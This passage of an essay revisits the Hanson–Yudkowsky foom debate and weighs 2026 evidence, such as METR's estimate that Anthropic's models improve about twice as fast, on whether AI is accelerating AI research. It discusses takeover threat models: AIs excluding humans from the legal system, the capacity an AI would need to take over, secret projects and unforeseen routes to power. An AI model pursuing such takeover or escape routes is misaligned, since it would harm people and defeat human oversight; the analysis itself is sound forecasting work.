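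When Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years, Hanson pointed out that people who noticed the AI after one year would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. A slow foom therefore needs secrecy as well as a strong feedback loop, which weakens the case for it.

Yudkowsky didn't think people would be safe even if Hanson was right about locality, because AIs that improved together could all leave humans behind and then agree to cut them out of the legal system. Hanson expected the AIs to keep property rights because they would need them to keep the peace among themselves. He said most economists would agree that selfish creatures can cooperate on a large scale through institutions. His answer assumes that the AIs couldn't exclude humans without damaging the rules they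 relied on, but Yudkowsky thought they could easily exclude humans and keep those rules intact.

### Content and architecture

Hanson suspected that whether AI growth would be local, meaning concentrated in one project, depended on what makes a mind capable. He distinguished a system's "architecture", its most important and least modular features, from its "content", its many small, modular ones. If AIs get better mainly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. A local foom would happen only if architecture mattered a great deal and one project found a rapid series of powerful insights about it.

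Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. The world has nearly ten billion people, so an AI would need roughly ten billion times one person's capacity to take over. That would take about 33 doublings from human level, and more if the AI started below it.

Yudkowsky had a different endpoint in mind. He guessed that an AI would need some years of help to reach a critical point, and would then have to improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million to develop nanotechnology, with further gains after that. This is only 7 to 20 doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights, if they exist, would be enough. Part of the disagreement about insights is therefore about whether an AI must match the output of the whole world or only be the first to reach one decisive technology.

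In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said intelligence is mostly architecture, and architecture is mostly deep insights. By intelligence he meant being able to learn many things rather than knowing them. He asked whether Hanson would describe a human baby as a good architecture fed with raw data. Hanson said a baby also inherits a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and its parents then direct its attention and tell it many things. By content he meant anything within the architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well, not only facts such as the capital of France. He thought an AI would have to inherit large amounts of this content from humanity.

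This brought the two men's positions closer, since Yudkowsky agreed that an AI must start with some built-in expectations. But it also blurred the distinction between architecture and content. If a good rule for directing attention counts as content, then so does some of what Yudkowsky called architecture, and it becomes hard to say whether a given discovery would support Hanson or Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky cited the human brain as evidence that large gains were still to come. Its advantage over a chimpanzee's is so far out of proportion to its size that he saw no sign of diminishing returns up to the human level. Beyond that level, he thought that correcting obvious flaws, such as chasing red herrings and clinging to silly ideas, could make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson found the chimpanzee comparison far from sufficient as evidence. He answered the point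 about flaws by saying that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Hanson didn't dispute that better minds were possible, but Yudkowsky hadn't shown that anyone, human or machine, could find the improvements quickly.

Hanson returned to the argument in February 2010 with a parody, "Is the City-ularity Near?". He imagined geniuses discovering a mathematical theory of cities, using it to design a city so good that everyone moved there, and spending the profits on better theories and finally on conquering the world. He wrote that nobody worries about this because a good city depends on getting lots of details right, and nobody ever knows enough to redesign one from scratch. He thought that minds also depend on getting lots of details right, and that nobody would know enough to redesign one from scratch either.

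The comparison explains Hanson's view better than it supports it. Nobody can copy New York, change the copy's street plan and see by the next morning whether it works better. An AI that could run copies of itself could do many such experiments, and might improve quickly through small changes without a grand theory of minds. Hanson could still reply that he expected rivals to copy improvements of this kind, found one detail at a time.

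## What does AI progress up to 2026 show?

General-purpose AI arrived before any self-improvement loop, and in a way that neither man foresaw well. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (the weights) that training adjusts. Most use one fairly simple design, the transformer. Developers improved them largely by training bigger networks on more text with far more computing power.

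Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He also expected AIs to use Cyc's hand-entered facts well before they could use ordinary writing. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter much more than hardware. He guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's.

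Years later, Yudkowsky wrote that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed to begin generalising, and by how fast they improved with more computing power. But another of his conclusions weakens his 2008 case: if scale alone could take AI to human level or somewhat beyond, capability could rise quickly without recursion, and AI might stay around that level for a while before any foom began.

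### Who predicted better?

The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the forecasts both men made in passing with what happened over the next fifteen years, to see whose view would have left a believer less surprised.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
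| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need a great deal of human knowledge? | No, given the right architecture | Yes | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |

Overall, the essay puts Hanson slightly ahead of Yudkowsky, or level with him for anyone who gives Cyc a lot of weight. Its strongest evidence is about computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, succeeded mainly because graphics chips let its makers train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power developers used for training runs doubled about every six months.

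Readers disputed several of these verdicts. One pointed out that a language model takes enormous computing power to train but can run on a laptop, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had guessed. Another answered that the laptop models were much less capable than the big ones and could not keep learning.

Sharing was the most contested point. Yudkowsky had predicted that different AIs would store their contents in wholly different languages. The essay notes that this can't be so, because developers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Critics replied that merging works only if the networks share a starting point and their early training, and that developers mostly throw an old model away and train the next from scratch. But hobbyists were already copying abilities from GPT-4 into smaller models by training them on its output, which doesn't require a common design. Methods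 spread even more easily, since a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. The spread of methods probably matters most for locality, and Hanson was right about it.

The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge has also become more mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman skill at Go without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of accumulated human skill mattered little. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to work without much accumulated knowledge. Language models, which are much more general, later turned out to need training on a large share of everything people have written.

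In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described a study of what had improved pretraining between 2019 and 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. This supports Hanson less than it may seem to, because most of the gain came from better methods of filtering text and producing synthetic text. A single project could discover such methods without collecting much new knowledge about the world.

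Yudkowsky has claimed that he argued for something like simple, general systems in his debate with Hanson, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no clear prediction of this. He did say that an AI able to do biology research would be able to learn many other jobs, but that describes the breadth of its abilities, and such an AI could still be very complicated inside.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

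None of this tested recursion, because in 2023 AI did little of the work of improving AI. By 2026 it was doing much more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much difference this made. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

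METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's models sped up less than the estimate suggests.

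METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence on how much AI contributed, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

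A faster pace can also come from a single good idea. Epoch AI, a research group, had already found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The development of these models looks more like Yudkowsky's "insight" than his "recursion".

Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump, with the model called Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The extra data points make a lasting change more likely, but they cover only a short period.

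Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The public can examine a benchmark trend, but has only METR's statement that the rest of the evidence supports the conclusion.

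The arrangement also differs from the one Yudkowsky imagined, in which an AI makes itself smarter by rewriting its own code. People instead use Claude to help build its successor, and METR found that Claude could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Still, unlike Engelbart's mouse, Claude now speeds up a large part of the work that produces its successor.

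### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

The first separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the developers' algorithms use that power. The growth rates of the two add together. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training compute still contributes one, software's contribution must triple to three. If software already supplied two-thirds of the growth, it must speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the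 size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them any more of it. Cotra assumes that labour L and experimental compute C matter equally, so that

research output = L^½ × C^½.

With C on its old path, tripling the output takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. The answer depends heavily on the exponent, as other values show:

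| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double output | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 times | 27 times |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2/3 | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Here, this means researchers who do everything ten times faster. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve much less.

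Informal polls of Anthropic's staff produced estimates as high as 12 times, but METR gave them little weight because people had answered without much thought. A July note by METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the same kind of formula gives 8^½, or about 2.8 times as much research. That figure leaves out any help with other tasks, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's, but the gap between 2.8 and 10 suggests how much depends on the assumptions.

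If, as Cotra calculates, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles overall progress, then most of the gain is lost to waiting for experiments or offset by harder problems. Jed described something similar at Intel, where chip designers used enormously more computing power but the schedule hardly changed.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, is above 1, and a doubled pace does not show that it is.

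Suppose people working without AI would make progress at a pace of 1. With k at 0.5, the pace rises to 1.5 after one round of feedback, then 1.75, then 1.875, and never passes 2. With k at 1.1, it reaches 2.1 after one round and 3.3 after two, and keeps rising. Seeing the pace roughly double once therefore doesn't show which case holds. Fermi's team saw the same pattern in the reactor, where the radiation rose and then levelled off after every movement of the rod except the last, when it kept rising.

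METR's figures give a rough idea of what k would be if the pace had already settled. Suppose progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the rise. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI accounts for 0.8 of the present 2, and k is 0.4. The same arithmetic for the low and high figures that METR considered plausible gives:

| Pace compared with before | k | Strengthening needed to reach k = 1 |
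|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 2 times | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

If the pace is still climbing, k is higher than this and could be above 1.

On 27 September, more than five weeks before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026) that the best data then available implied the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds loosely to a k of 0.1 to 0.2, since Naam's model differs from this one, and would make progress only 11% to 25% faster. His estimate agrees with the lowest row of METR's range, not the middle one.

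METR's report considerably weakens one of Naam's reasons, that he saw no sign of acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected little acceleration this year, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The report doesn't undermine Naam's other reasons, such as the rising cost of each new advance. Naam himself said that he could be wrong and that the field needed better data.

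The value of k could also change, rising as AI takes over more kinds of research or falling as problems get harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. However, Anthropic's redactions include the detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

Patel's reason to expect k to rise is that AI research has good automatic tests. For instance, a model that predicts unseen text better has measurably improved. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is in choosing a measure that an AI can't game. The same worry applies to Anthropic's scores, which METR warned might not reflect progress on broader, less clearly defined tasks.

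Forecasters have moved towards Cotra's view since the report, though by very different amounts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", has shortened its forecasts dramatically. Unlike the group, Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. In May, months before METR's report, Jack Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance in *Import AI 455* that AI would do AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028.

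Ege Erdil, another researcher, is much more doubtful. In a podcast debate on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

These dates vary widely among people who have all seen the same report, which suggests that they disagree mainly about how k will change. Even the earliest date would not mean a foom in the "weeks or hours" Yudkowsky first had in mind, but a takeoff lasting a year would fit within the two years he later allowed.

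### Magic and mathematics

Mathematics offers the nearest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's "magic". According to Patel, OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, the oldest of which dates from 1859, and offered a million dollars for each solution.

Solving an open math problem takes an AI beyond what the best mathematicians had managed, but it isn't magic in Yudkowsky's sense. Unlike a wolf facing a gun, people had stated the problem precisely and knew what would count as a solution. They can also check a proof without understanding how the AI found it.

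An unforeseen route to power would differ from a mathematical proof, because nobody would have written down the question in advance and the only way to check the answer might be to watch what happened. The route would also have to work in the physical world, while a proof only has to follow from its axioms.

Solving an open problem also doesn't break a limit, because nobody had shown that these problems couldn't be solved. The second law of thermodynamics, by contrast, is a limit with a great deal of experimental evidence behind it.

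Success in mathematics may also be a poor predictor of skill at other kinds of work. Patel says the same model can't edit his videos. He still expects narrow skill at AI research to have wide effects, because better learning methods improve models at many tasks at once.

### How far ahead is the leader?

Hanson thought rivals would stay close if they could learn what the leader knew. Outsiders can't measure the leader's advantage directly, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves. When METR examined Anthropic's internal models, they were more advanced than its public ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that AI companies get more out of even the same models, because they run them with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do.

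METR's results are weak evidence for locality. The acceleration was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times when METR included every company's, which could mean that one company is pulling away. But both explanations METR offered for the difference concern how well the scores measure Anthropic's models.

A lead of any length also represents more progress when research speeds up. If research moves twice as fast, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. If Cotra is right about the tenfold gain in labour, the same lead equals two and a half years of research time at the old pace, although the shortage of computing power for experiments would keep the leader from getting the full benefit.

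Anthropic's redactions are also evidence about locality. The company evidently believes that rivals could use what it knows, as Hanson would expect. It is keeping that knowledge to itself, as UberTool did in Hanson's thought experiment. Unlike UberTool, it sells its best tools to the public, including people who build competing models, though it decides when to release each one.
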